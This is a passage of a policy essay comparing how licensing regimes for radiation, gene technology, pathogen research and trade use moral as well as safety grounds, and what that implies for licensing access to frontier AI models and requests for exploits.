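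Specialists fear that the new ban will hinder useful research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, welcomed parts of the 2025 order but warned in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the order threatened research that protects Americans. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries about preparing for outbreaks. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) points out that the paperwork will extend far beyond virology, because institutions with federal money must check all their life-science research against the definitions, including work that nobody suspects of being dangerous.

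The third flu proposal is the best evidence that review can help without stopping the science. The researchers found a way to continue without an enhanced pathogen, which they might never have looked for if reviewers hadn't asked. A ban gives researchers an even stronger reason to look for safer methods, but leaves them no way to proceed if none exists.

Neither system covers privately funded scientists. A self-funded American company must register under the Select Agent Program if it uses a listed pathogen, and inspectors will check its safety and security plans. But the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to carry out the same reviews, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for a grant. In 2016, NSABB recommended closing this gap. The White House now says doing so will require a new law, and Jones Day (2026) reported in November that officials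 were still due to explore the options.

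## Radiation and gene technology: refusing uses that are safe

Laws on radiation and gene technology explicitly let governments refuse a use without proving that it is dangerous. Anyone who wants to use radiation in a new way must first show that the use is worthwhile. Norway's government considers ethics and benefit to society when deciding whether a company may sell a genetically modified crop. EU and world trade law allow some refusals of this kind, but judges have asked governments to prove that their moral reasons are genuine and consistently applied.

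### Justification comes before dose limits

Radiation protection has three main principles. Justification means a use must do more good than harm, optimisation means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, and dose limits cap the exposure of workers and the public. *GSG 5*, a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), puts justification first, so a government or regulator decides whether a type of use is justified before anyone considers a licence for a particular case.

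Regulators exempt some weak radioactive sources from licensing, but only if the use is already justified, however small the dose. For example, a company might want to sell a toy ring that glows because it contains a little tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. Even if the ring would give a child a smaller dose than a single flight, the company must show that the ring is worth making before it can ask for an exemption.

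According to the guide, a radiation regulator has to be competent at assessing radiation but is unlikely to have "any special competence" in judging benefits to society. Its decisions may therefore reflect the personal views of the official who makes them. To address this, the IAEA recommends consultation, scaled to the social importance of the use as well as the dose.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, the expert body behind the principle, says the decision usually falls to governments because radiation may be only a small part of the total harm. It requires only a positive net benefit and considers finding the best alternative beyond a radiation authority's job. The IAEA therefore tells officials to consider methods that need no radiation, but not to refuse a use merely because one exists. British embryo law is stricter because the HFEA must refuse a project that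 does not need human embryos.

### Toys, jewellery and art

The IAEA's safety standards, which the guide quotes, rule out three kinds of use in advance:

- the "deliberate addition of radioactive substances" to food, drink, cosmetics and similar products, apart from justified medical uses
- the "frivolous use of radiation or radioactive substances" in products such as toys and personal jewellery
- images of people made with radiation "as a form of art or for publicity purposes"

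According to the guide, jewellery is covered where the radioactive substance has "no function other than decoration". A brooch coloured with uranium is therefore unjustified, but a luminous diving watch is not covered, because the wearer needs the glow to read the time. An artist may not X-ray a hand to make a picture for a gallery, even at the same dose a hospital may use to look for a broken finger.

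The rule against these brooches rests on a moral judgment, even though it appears in a safety standard. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a use with no benefit, because nothing would justify its risk, but people who buy brooches enjoy wearing them. The standards treat that enjoyment as too trivial to count, without any attempt to measure it or ask the buyers.

Purpose also determines whether officials may use radiation to scan people for hidden objects. The standards never allow scans to detect theft and normally don't allow them to detect smuggling. Only a government may approve scans for objects that threaten national security. The same machine could find a stolen diamond or a bomb, so the rules depend on how important it is to find each one.

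The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considers whether a consumer product is useful. In 1965 its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted a policy of weighing a product's apparent usefulness against the radiation exposure it would cause, and expressed doubt about the benefit of toys, novelties and adornments. The NRC updated the policy in 2014. Its regulations let people own certain self-luminous products without a licence, but this exemption doesn't cover toys, adornments or products for "frivolous purposes". Americans can therefore buy a gun sight lit by a sealed tube of tritium, but shops may not sell the same tube on a key ring.

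The commission does not apply this strictly to all jewellery. It licenses companies to distribute topaz and other gemstones coloured in a reactor, once their radioactivity has fallen to a low level. The stones are purely decorative, so they seem as frivolous as the key ring. The commission may allow them only because the trade was already established.

A rule against frivolous uses would give an AI regulator grounds to refuse the television producer who wanted exploits for a game show. Judging by the gemstone case, the regulator would then have to explain why it treated other entertainment differently.

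### Who decides in Britain

In Britain, ministers decide which uses of radiation are justified. The UK government's guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), says that weighing the benefits against the harms is "likely to be subjective" in most cases. Some methods assign a monetary value to a dose of radiation, but not everyone accepts them.

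Before deciding, the minister must consult nine public bodies, including the nuclear safety regulator, the health and safety regulator and the food standards agencies. None of them can block the decision. The minister must also be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice. For nuclear power, Defra, the environment department, decides because the energy department is responsible for nuclear policy. This keeps the decision away from the department that most wants new reactors, although both departments belong to a government that supports them.

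Approval takes the form of secondary legislation, and the minister publishes the reasons for approving or refusing an application. A refused applicant can reapply with new evidence. In 2026, applicants for early access to frontier models in the United States had neither published reasons nor a published standard.

The regulations separately ban deliberately adding radioactive substances to personal ornaments and to toys for children under 14, as well as importing or exporting these goods. The bans apply without any weighing, so a toymaker cannot get an exemption by proving that the dose is harmless.

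A practice counts as existing if anyone was lawfully carrying it out in the UK before 6 February 2018. Existing practices may continue unless a minister reviews them and finds them unjustified, and anyone may request a review by offering new and important evidence. The government's list of existing practices includes X-raying suspected smugglers, and examining people for insurance or legal purposes without a medical reason. Under the IAEA's standards, both are normally unjustified. Britain may have good reasons for allowing them, but a company that invented either practice today would have to justify it first.

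### A reactor decision and a shorter procedure

The latest British decision concerns a small modular reactor designed by Rolls-Royce. In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, asked the government to justify the reactor. Defra consulted the public between October and December 2025 and received 50 responses. On 13 March 2026 the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, decided that the reactor was justified.

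In the UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR*, Reynolds found significant benefits for the climate and the economy, "very limited" potential harm to health, manageable waste, an acceptable effect on the environment, and no significant risk to safety or security. She did not consider where the reactors would go, because other regulators assess local effects.

Defra had said it expected to consult again on the proposed decision. The law did not require a second consultation, and Reynolds dropped it because she thought the benefits so clearly outweighed the harms that another consultation would serve no purpose. But the first consultation had asked mainly whether the reactor was a new type of practice and whether the application contained enough information, so the public had less chance to comment on whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

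Parliament still had to approve the decision. Only three people spoke when a House of Lords committee debated it on 7 July, according to Hansard's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026). The decision received far less attention than embryo research did, perhaps because successive governments had already settled their policy on nuclear power. The regulations became law later in July.

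By then, an independent taskforce had criticised the whole justification process for new reactors of this kind (light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel). In the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the taskforce called the process "duplicative" and said that other regulatory stages already serve its purpose.

The UK government accepted the aim in its response, published on the same day as the Rolls-Royce decision, but chose a different method. It promised that within six months its nuclear development company, Great British Energy – Nuclear, would help submit a single application covering all light-water reactors. The application would use the procedure for determining whether a practice is new or already exists. If the environment secretary agreed that these reactors belonged to an existing type, developers would no longer need a separate decision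 for each design. The government would then simplify the process for other reactors and consider changing the law if that was not enough.

The taskforce has a good point about reactors. Ministers have decided many times that Britain should have nuclear power, and water-cooled designs differ mostly in safety, cost and waste. The argument is much weaker for a new consumer product or a new reason for scanning people, because there may be no earlier decision on whether the use is worthwhile. The proposed changes concern reactors and would not affect the bans on toys and ornaments.

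### Norway's Gene Technology Act

Norway requires more of gene technology than that its benefits outweigh its harms. Its Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires people to produce and use genetically modified organisms in an ethically justifiable and socially acceptable way, in line with sustainable development and without harming health or the environment. When a company wants to release or sell such an organism, the authorities must also give considerable weight to whether it would benefit society and promote sustainable development, so they can refuse a crop that has passed its safety assessment.

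A scientific committee assesses risks to health and the environment, and the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board advises on benefit, sustainability and ethics. The government appoints the board's members from a range of backgrounds. The environmental authorities and the government make the decision and can reject the board's advice.

Words such as "sustainable" and "ethical" could justify almost any answer, so the board has developed questions to make them more precise. On benefit, it asks whether people need the product, whether it would solve a problem in society, and whether something else would solve the problem better. It also asks whether the product would damage existing production worth keeping. On sustainability, it considers effects in other countries, on future generations, and on the distribution of wealth. On ethics, it considers whether the product conflicts with widely shared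 values and how it affects vulnerable groups.

Some of these questions have factual answers. An agronomist can estimate whether a blight-resistant potato would reduce spraying, and an economist can estimate what the seed would cost small farmers. Board members can still disagree about how much reduced spraying matters if farmers become dependent on one seed company. But the questions make it clearer where members disagree, and applicants know in advance what evidence to bring.

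Norway's refusal of maize T25 appears to be the clearest on such grounds. The maize's developers engineered it to survive glufosinate-ammonium, a weedkiller that Norway had largely stopped its own farmers from using because of the danger to health. The maize itself posed no obvious threat to Norwegians. The ethical objection was that by buying it, Norway would leave farmers abroad to risk using a chemical it considered too dangerous for its own farmers.

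The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to ordinary crops grown abroad with weedkillers that Norway bans. A government that refuses only the genetically modified version needs a further reason. It could say that T25 was modified specifically to tolerate this chemical, whereas farmers can grow ordinary maize without the chemical.

Norway has also approved imports of cut carnations genetically modified to change their colour. The social benefit of a new flower colour is small, so Norway seems to accept a small benefit when the risk is very low. The IAEA's standards would not allow a radioactive brooch on the same grounds.

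### How EU countries can opt out of growing modified crops

EU countries have less freedom than Norway to refuse a product, because one approved for the EU market can normally be sold in all of them. Norway is in that market but not in the EU, and it negotiated an exception that lets it keep applying its broader test.

For years EU governments that disliked genetically modified crops had to argue that the crops were dangerous, often against the findings of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses their risks for the whole EU. Directive 2015/412 gave them another way to refuse. EFSA still assesses safety, and the EU still authorises each crop, but a member state can restrict or ban its cultivation for other reasons. The directive lists seven examples:

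- environmental policy objectives
- town and country planning
- land use
- social and economic effects
- keeping modified material out of other products
- agricultural policy objectives
- public policy

A state cannot give public policy as its only reason, and none of its reasons may conflict with EFSA's assessment of environmental risk. For example, if EFSA has found that a type of maize does not harm bees, a government cannot ban it to protect bees. But the government may ban it to protect the income of organic farmers, if the ban is proportionate and does not discriminate.

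The directive also offers an easier route that requires no reasons. While the EU is considering an application, a state can ask that the company's authorisation exclude its territory. If the company does not object, the exclusion takes effect. Transitional rules allowed the same for crops already authorised or under consideration. Seventeen member states, along with regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom, used these rules in 2015 to exclude MON 810, an insect-resistant maize made by Monsanto. Monsanto did not object, so these governments never had to show that their reasons were good or genuine.

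The opt-out covers only the growing of modified crops. A French farmer may be barred from planting a modified maize but can still feed imported modified maize to pigs if the EU has approved it as feed. This protects trade within the EU, but it makes the opt-out a poor tool for people who think genetic modification is wrong in itself, since they would presumably object to buying the crop as well.

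The EU's newer rules on gene editing narrow the opt-out further. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the text in December 2025. Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The rules treat these plants much like ordinary ones, and member states cannot ban their cultivation. Other gene-edited plants, including those engineered to tolerate weedkillers, fall into category 2, where stricter rules still apply and states keep the right to opt out.

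This makes a moral choice depend on a technical boundary. Geneticists can count the changes in a plant's DNA and compare them with what breeders could achieve. But someone who objects to editing living things will object just as much to wheat with three changes as to wheat with thirty. Legislators evidently decided that this objection should not be enough reason for a country to ban growing category 1 plants.

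### Poland's appeal to public morality

Before the 2015 directive, Poland had tried to rely on moral grounds without special permission. In 2006 it banned trade in genetically modified seed and kept modified varieties out of its national seed catalogue. The European Commission took Poland to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU rules on modified organisms and seeds.

Poland replied that its law protected public morality, citing Christian and humanist values and the religious belief that people should not manipulate organisms created by God. It argued that the EU rules dealt with health and the environment, and so left member states free to act on ethical grounds.

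In *Commission v Poland*, decided in July 2009, the court ruled against Poland without settling whether that was correct. It held that a government relying on public morality has to prove that morality was the real purpose of its law, and that Poland had not done so with general statements about the country's religious values. The court also said a government could not set aside common rules simply because part of the public disagreed with them.

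The court ruled on the evidence and did not decide whether the moral objection was mistaken or whether Catholic teaching is relevant to seed law. Poland would have had a better chance if its legislators had recorded the moral purpose when they passed the law, explained why a trade ban served it, and kept it separate from worries about pollution. It might still have lost, because the court left open whether Poland could rely on moral grounds at all.

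Requiring proof makes it harder to disguise protectionism as morality. It can also defeat sincere moral objections, because legislators often vote for the same law for different reasons. One Polish member of parliament might sincerely have thought genetic modification sinful while a colleague worried about harm to butterflies. The court's test is easiest to meet when a legislature has one clearly stated motive, which is probably uncommon.

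### Seal products and the demand for consistency

Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lists public morals as a ground for restricting imports. The EU relied on this exception to defend its 2009 ban on the sale of seal products. Sealskin coats are safe to wear, but many Europeans objected to the way hunters killed seals, and EU legislators did not want the European market to support it.

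Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In May 2014 the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. It did not require scientific proof of a risk to morals, and it left each member some freedom to define morality by its own values.

Canada also complained that Europeans tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and deer hunts. The Appellate Body held that a member does not have to treat similar moral concerns the same way. This is sensible, because legislatures would probably not end any cruelty to animals if they had to end all of it at once.

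The EU nevertheless lost on how it applied the ban. It had made an exception for seals hunted by Inuit and other indigenous communities, partly to protect their way of life. In practice nearly all seal products from Greenland qualified, while most from Canada and Norway did not. The Appellate Body found three main faults:

- The EU had not explained how the exception fitted its concern for animal welfare, since indigenous hunters can also cause seals to suffer.
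- Parts of the exception were vague enough that products from largely commercial hunts might get through.
- The EU had not made comparable efforts to help Canadian Inuit use the exception.

The WTO therefore requires only a fairly narrow kind of consistency. The EU could ban seal products and leave other hunting alone, but once it made exceptions to the ban, it had to justify them by the ban's moral purpose and apply them fairly between countries. In 2015 the EU kept the ban but removed an exception for seals killed to manage fish stocks, and required indigenous hunters to take account of animal welfare as far as their way of life allowed.

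## Whether moral grounds can carry a licensing decision

Norway's refusal of maize T25 and the IAEA's rule against radioactive brooches both depend on judgements about what is right or worth having. Whether such judgements can justify refusing a licence depends partly on who makes them, so it helps to separate three questions:

1. May a legislature write moral limits into a licensing law?
2. May a regulator add moral limits that the legislature left out?
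3. May a scientific body impose moral limits in the name of its expertise?

Someone could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the other two. For example, a voter might accept Parliament's ban on choosing a child's sex for social reasons but object if a panel of geneticists had announced the same ban as a scientific finding.

One argument for giving regulators and scientists more freedom is that their technical decisions already involve moral judgements. If so, a regulator who refuses to permit a use they consider worthless may only be making openly the kind of moral judgement that regulators routinely make.

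### Values inside technical decisions

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a moral judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

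The same reasoning applies to a request for an exploit. Suppose the request is malicious with probability *p*. A good use gains *B*, a misuse costs *H*, and refusing gains and costs nothing. On average, granting the request is worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*

which is positive when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*). If *B* is 1, the highest acceptable risk depends entirely on *H*. The table shows what happens under two values of *H* if a reviewer grants 1,000 requests and 0.5% of them, or five, are malicious.

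| Cost of a misuse (*H*) | Highest acceptable risk | Gain from 995 good uses | Loss from 5 misuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 995 | 495 | Grant |
| 999 | 0.1% | 995 | 4,995 | Refuse |

Two reviewers could therefore have the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. They might agree that each misuse would shut down a hospital's records for a day, and disagree only about how many successful security tests would make up for that. Experts can estimate the damage, but *H* also includes a judgement of how much the damage matters.

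The formula leaves out, among other things, whether attackers can easily get the same exploit elsewhere. If they can, refusing the request prevents little harm, and *H* should be much lower. Anthropic made roughly this argument when it said that weaker models could do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5.

### Could scientists just report the probability?

One objection to Rudner is that analysts can supply *p* and leave *B* and *H* to a minister. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin both made similar arguments. Rudner's answer was that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

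That answer doesn't show that the remaining value judgement is large. If analysts report that *p* lies between 0.2% and 0.8%, a minister who sets *H* at 99 should grant the requests, and one who sets it at 999 should refuse them. How cautiously the analysts chose a figure within that range would not change either decision.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes a better case by looking at choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, or none. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer.

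When a pathologist classifies doubtful slides in a dioxin study, calling them cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while calling them healthy may leave people exposed. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, notes that officials in Maine used an industry-sponsored re-examination of slides to weaken the state's water standards. She argues that scientists must consider the consequences of their classifications, because officials rarely have the expertise to redo them.

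Someone estimating *p* for an AI model would face the same difficulty. Suppose a reviewer labels 10,000 past requests and finds 50 that are plainly malicious and 100 that are doubtful. Counting the doubtful ones as innocent gives a risk of 0.5%, and counting them as malicious gives 1.5%. With *H* at 99, the first figure leads to approval and the second to refusal. A minister who saw only the final figure would not know that the decision depended on how the doubtful requests were counted.

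Philosophers still disagree about how far this argument goes. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts some criticism of Rudner but concludes that advisers to policy makers cannot avoid value judgements in practice. Brian MacGillivray has defended value-free risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method can resolve every trade-off between errors. In the labelling example, the reviewer could report both 0.5% and 1.5% and explain the difference. That would return much of the choice to the minister, but it would be impractical for every small decision in a long study.

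### Questions that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg described as "trans-scientific" those questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One was whether a very low dose of radiation, 150 millirems, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Another was how often a reactor will have a catastrophic accident, which nobody can measure without running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

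He also included questions about what is valuable, such as which areas of science deserve more money. *Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that had published his article of the same title, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. Licensing raises both kinds of question. Years of records might show how often approved testers misuse a model, but no number of records would show whether a television game show is a good enough reason to hand out exploits.

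Weinberg wanted scientists to say where their knowledge ends. For disputed factual questions beyond that point, he favoured formal hearings like those for American reactor licences, where opponents could cross-examine the experts. Where people disagreed about values, he thought the decision had to be political. He quoted the political theorist Harold Laski, who wrote that an expert's judgement on anything beyond fact brings "a scheme of values which has no special validity about it".

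This is a good reason to answer no to the question about scientific bodies. Toxicologists may have to decide how to classify a doubtful slide, since nobody else can, but that gives them no special authority over whether people may wear radioactive brooches. A legislature could still appoint scientists to a body that makes moral decisions. Their authority would then come from the legislature, and their scientific training would be only one qualification among several.

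### Setting a weight and banning a use

The argument from hidden values also gives regulators less support than it first seems to, because deciding how heavily to weigh a misuse is different from banning a use that harms nobody. If *p* is zero, any use with some benefit passes under the formula. Even if the game show were worth only 0.01 and *H* were 99, it would pass as long as *p* stayed below about one in 10,000.

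Douglas draws a related distinction between indirect and direct roles for values. Values play an indirect role when they determine how much evidence to demand, given how harmful a mistake would be. They play a direct role when they rule out an act because of what it is. For example, experimenting on people without their consent is wrong even if the results are accurate. She notes that philosophers widely accept a direct role for values in deciding whether a technology is desirable.

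A law that requires a regulator to keep a capability safe implicitly gives it some power to choose how cautious to be. But the regulator needs separate authority to refuse safe uses because it finds them degrading or silly.

A regulator could blur this distinction by giving entertainment a value of zero. The limit on risk would then also be zero, and since no request is risk-free, the regulator would have banned the game show without admitting it. The rule against radioactive brooches treats the wearer's enjoyment similarly. Rudner's remedy was to make value judgements explicit, which a legislature could do by requiring regulators to publish their weights. It could also require them to count every lawful benefit, however trivial they think it.

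### Disagreement among citizens

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. On that view, a regulator may refuse to license an exploit that would endanger a hospital's patients but should not judge entertainment. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens should justify the use of state power by reasons that others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. He applied this mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so his argument is more relevant to the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support than to jewellery.

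Michael Sandel argued in *Justice* (2009) that the state cannot always be neutral on moral questions. If it permits research that destroys embryos, it has rejected the view that embryos are persons, even if it calls the permission neutral. Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), pointed out that people disagree about rights and justice as well as about religion and the good life. He saw voting as a way to settle such questions that respects everyone equally, so he considered moral disagreement a reason to let a legislature decide.

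Waldron's reply seems right for legislatures. It gives little support to an unelected regulator who adds a moral limit of their own, and no support to a company's safety team that does so. A vote also doesn't make the result just, since a majority can treat a minority badly after a fair debate. Democratic authorisation therefore also needs constitutional rights or some other protection.

### Arbitrary enforcement

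In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal theorist Lon Fuller listed ways a legal system can fail, including keeping rules secret, making them impossible to understand and enforcing something different from what they say. Letting officials refuse "unworthy" uses risks at least the last two. One official might approve a documentary about hacking and reject a comedy, and another might do the opposite.

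But a moral rule can be as clear as a technical one. The 14-day limit on embryo research, which Warnock thought anyone could check by counting, is easier to apply than the US ban on pathogen research with a "substantial risk" of certain results, because the US policy never defines that phrase. The objection therefore applies mainly to vague rules. Britain's ban on radioactive personal ornaments gives an official much less discretion than a ban on "frivolous" products would.

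Clear rules also exclude some uses that legislators would probably have allowed. For example, a ban on using exploits for entertainment might stop a drama that would have persuaded hospitals to repair their networks. Legislators can write exceptions, but each one makes the rule harder to apply.

### Prejudice presented as principle

In a 1959 lecture, the English judge Patrick Devlin argued that a shared morality holds society together and that the law may protect it. He thought legislators could find that morality in the strong feelings of an ordinary juror, including disgust. The dispute began with a committee's proposal to stop punishing men for private, consensual sex with each other, so there was a real danger of mistaking prejudice for morality.

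H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that societies collapse when they tolerate private conduct most people dislike. Ronald Dworkin replied more narrowly in *Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals* (1966). He accepted that a community's morality could matter to legislators, but argued that they must first check whether people had moral reasons for their views, because what people call a moral conviction may be a prejudice, a personal aversion or a false belief about the facts.

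Dworkin's test explains why published reasons are valuable. If officials refuse fertility researchers from one religious group because they "lack integrity", a written decision lets a court ask what the researchers did to deserve that description. In *Commission v Poland*, the EU's judges similarly wanted proof that morality was the law's real purpose. However, a careful official can write respectable reasons for a decision made out of spite. Published reasons work best when a reviewing court can also see earlier drafts and compare how officials treated similar applicants.

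### The cost of refusing a safe use

Moral limits also sacrifice benefits. Suppose each of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% risk of malice, each good use brings a benefit of 1, and each misuse does harm of 99. Granting them all would, on average, bring a benefit of 999 and do harm of 99. A legislature that bans the use gives up the net benefit of 900. The people who lose most, perhaps patients if the use is research on a fatal disease, may not share the moral objection.

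The ban can still be justified, since most people accept that some profitable or useful things are wrong, but its supporters should be willing to say who loses from it and what they lose. A legislature can also require a review every few years, because a benefit that looked trivial when it passed the law may become important later. Review is less useful to people who object in principle, since a larger benefit would not change their minds.

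### What American regulators may consider

Under American law, whether a regulator can base a decision on moral grounds depends mainly on what Congress told it to consider. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a car safety rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered manufacturers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, which the road-safety agency estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency cancelled the rule in 1981 because manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could easily detach most of them.

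The Supreme Court held that the cancellation was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use for badly reasoned decisions. The agency had found a problem with detachable belts but had not considered requiring airbags instead. According to the ruling on FindLaw, judges may not substitute their own judgement for an agency's, but the agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

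The court also said that an agency acts arbitrarily if it has "relied on factors which Congress has not intended it to consider", which Mark and Scher quote in their study of AI regulation. If Congress created a regulator to reduce cybersecurity risk, the regulator could probably not refuse the game show for being vulgar. *Gonzales v. Oregon* reached a similar result for the Attorney General's view of assisted suicide. But a statute's silence does not always exclude a factor, and for years courts let agencies consider logically relevant factors that Congress had not mentioned. A regulator might therefore be allowed to consider how useful a test is, but vulgarity has little to do with cybersecurity.

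Congress can still write moral limits itself. If it required the regulator by statute to refuse exploits for entertainment, the regulator would be relying on a factor that Congress intended it to consider.

### A political decision with technical reasons

Officials may also give technical reasons for a decision they made on other grounds. In December 2011 the Food and Drug Administration concluded that Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, was safe to sell without a prescription or an age limit. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency the same day, saying the manufacturer had not supplied information she considered essential. Girls under 17 therefore still needed a prescription.

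In his own summary of *Tummino v. Hamburg*, Judge Korman (2013) describes more than a decade of political interference, under two presidents, in decisions about emergency contraceptives. In 2003 an advisory committee voted 27 to 1 for sale without a prescription, but the Bush White House stopped the FDA from following its advice. In April 2013 Korman ordered the government to lift the restrictions on these contraceptives, though it could limit the change to the one-pill version if it genuinely thought the difference between versions mattered.

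The judge later called Sebelius's action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent", according to RAPS's *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal*. The Washington Times (2013) reports that he thought the dispute was more heated because some users would be adolescents whose sexual activity many people disapproved of. JURIST's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy* (2013) reports that he also doubted Sebelius had the power to issue her order.

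The ruling shows that a court can examine whether political motives lie behind an agency's technical reasons, but it does not make every political motive unlawful. Korman also found that the science did not support Sebelius's decision and that she had departed from the FDA's usual practice. She might have won if the evidence had been evenly balanced. The government withdrew its appeal in July 2013, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning.

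The case also gives a reason to limit secrecy. Korman could compare Sebelius's order with a memorandum in which an FDA official explained the agency's normal approach. If officials had never written down their normal approach, a firm refused early access to a frontier model would find it much harder to show that they had departed from it.

### Who decides what a statute means

The 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* greatly weakened any argument that a word such as "legitimate" gives a regulator room for moral judgement. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency, though they can still find the agency's reading persuasive if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

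If Congress passed a law allowing exploits for "legitimate security purposes", a court would therefore decide whether "legitimate" means only legal and authorised or also morally worthwhile. The regulator could not settle the question by declaring game shows illegitimate. Congress could still explicitly delegate the choice by telling the regulator to weigh each use's benefit to society, as Norway does for gene technology, but it would have to give enough guidance to meet the constitutional requirement of an "intelligible" standard.

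Mark and Scher think the authority would have to be especially clear for AI because of *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" before an agency could make a decision of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier models in general. If they are right, an agency that added moral limits under an old statute might lack the power to license the models at all, as well as the power to impose those limits.

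### When a licence restricts speech

Even Congress has limited power to restrict speech, and some of what an AI licence covers may count as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption as a military technology, so he needed an export licence to publish the human-readable source code. He argued that needing a licence was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking.

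In Bernstein's case, a federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the full court never decided the question, so the case is influential but binds no court today. It also left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version that a machine runs.

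Mark and Scher apply the distinction to the parts of an AI model:

- **Training algorithms** are probably protected, because engineers write them in readable code and use them to exchange ideas.
- **Weights** are probably not protected, because they are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads.
- **Outputs** are probably protected as the speech of the person using the model, and because listeners have a right to receive information.

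By contrast, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model's outputs are not speech because the model intends nothing. That conclusion seems hasty when a user asks a model to polish a political speech and then delivers it. The argument is more persuasive when an AI agent writes and runs thousands of lines of code that no person will ever read.

Exploits are a difficult case because security researchers publish them to explain flaws, but computers can also run them. American courts have often upheld restrictions on what software does, even when they assumed the code was partly speech. They have done so for files used to make untraceable guns and for software that simulates nuclear reactions. A licence requirement for working exploits would have a good chance of surviving on the same reasoning.

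Mark and Scher say that if a court treated a licence as a restraint on speech, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a rule requiring the government to justify each refusal. A court can excuse the government from these safeguards if the licence regulates only the time, place or manner of speech. The unpublished framework of August 2026 would probably fail the requirement for clear standards.

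Judges are strictest when a restriction depends on what the speech is about. The government must then show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and limits little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think a filter on instructions for biological weapons could meet this test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban legal training for peaceful purposes for two designated terrorist groups without proving that either was about to attack the United States.

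A refusal on moral grounds would be harder to defend because the government could not point to a comparable danger. If officials denied the television producer an exploit because they thought the programme worthless, the producer could accuse them of judging the content of television. The government would do better to argue that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, regardless of who wanted it or for what programme.

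The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so Anthropic could refuse a game show producer simply because its staff dislike game shows. If officials had chosen Anthropic's customers, however, the producer could argue that the government had really made the decision. To prove it, the producer would need to know who made the decision and why, and in 2026 neither the companies nor the White House gave rejected applicants that information.
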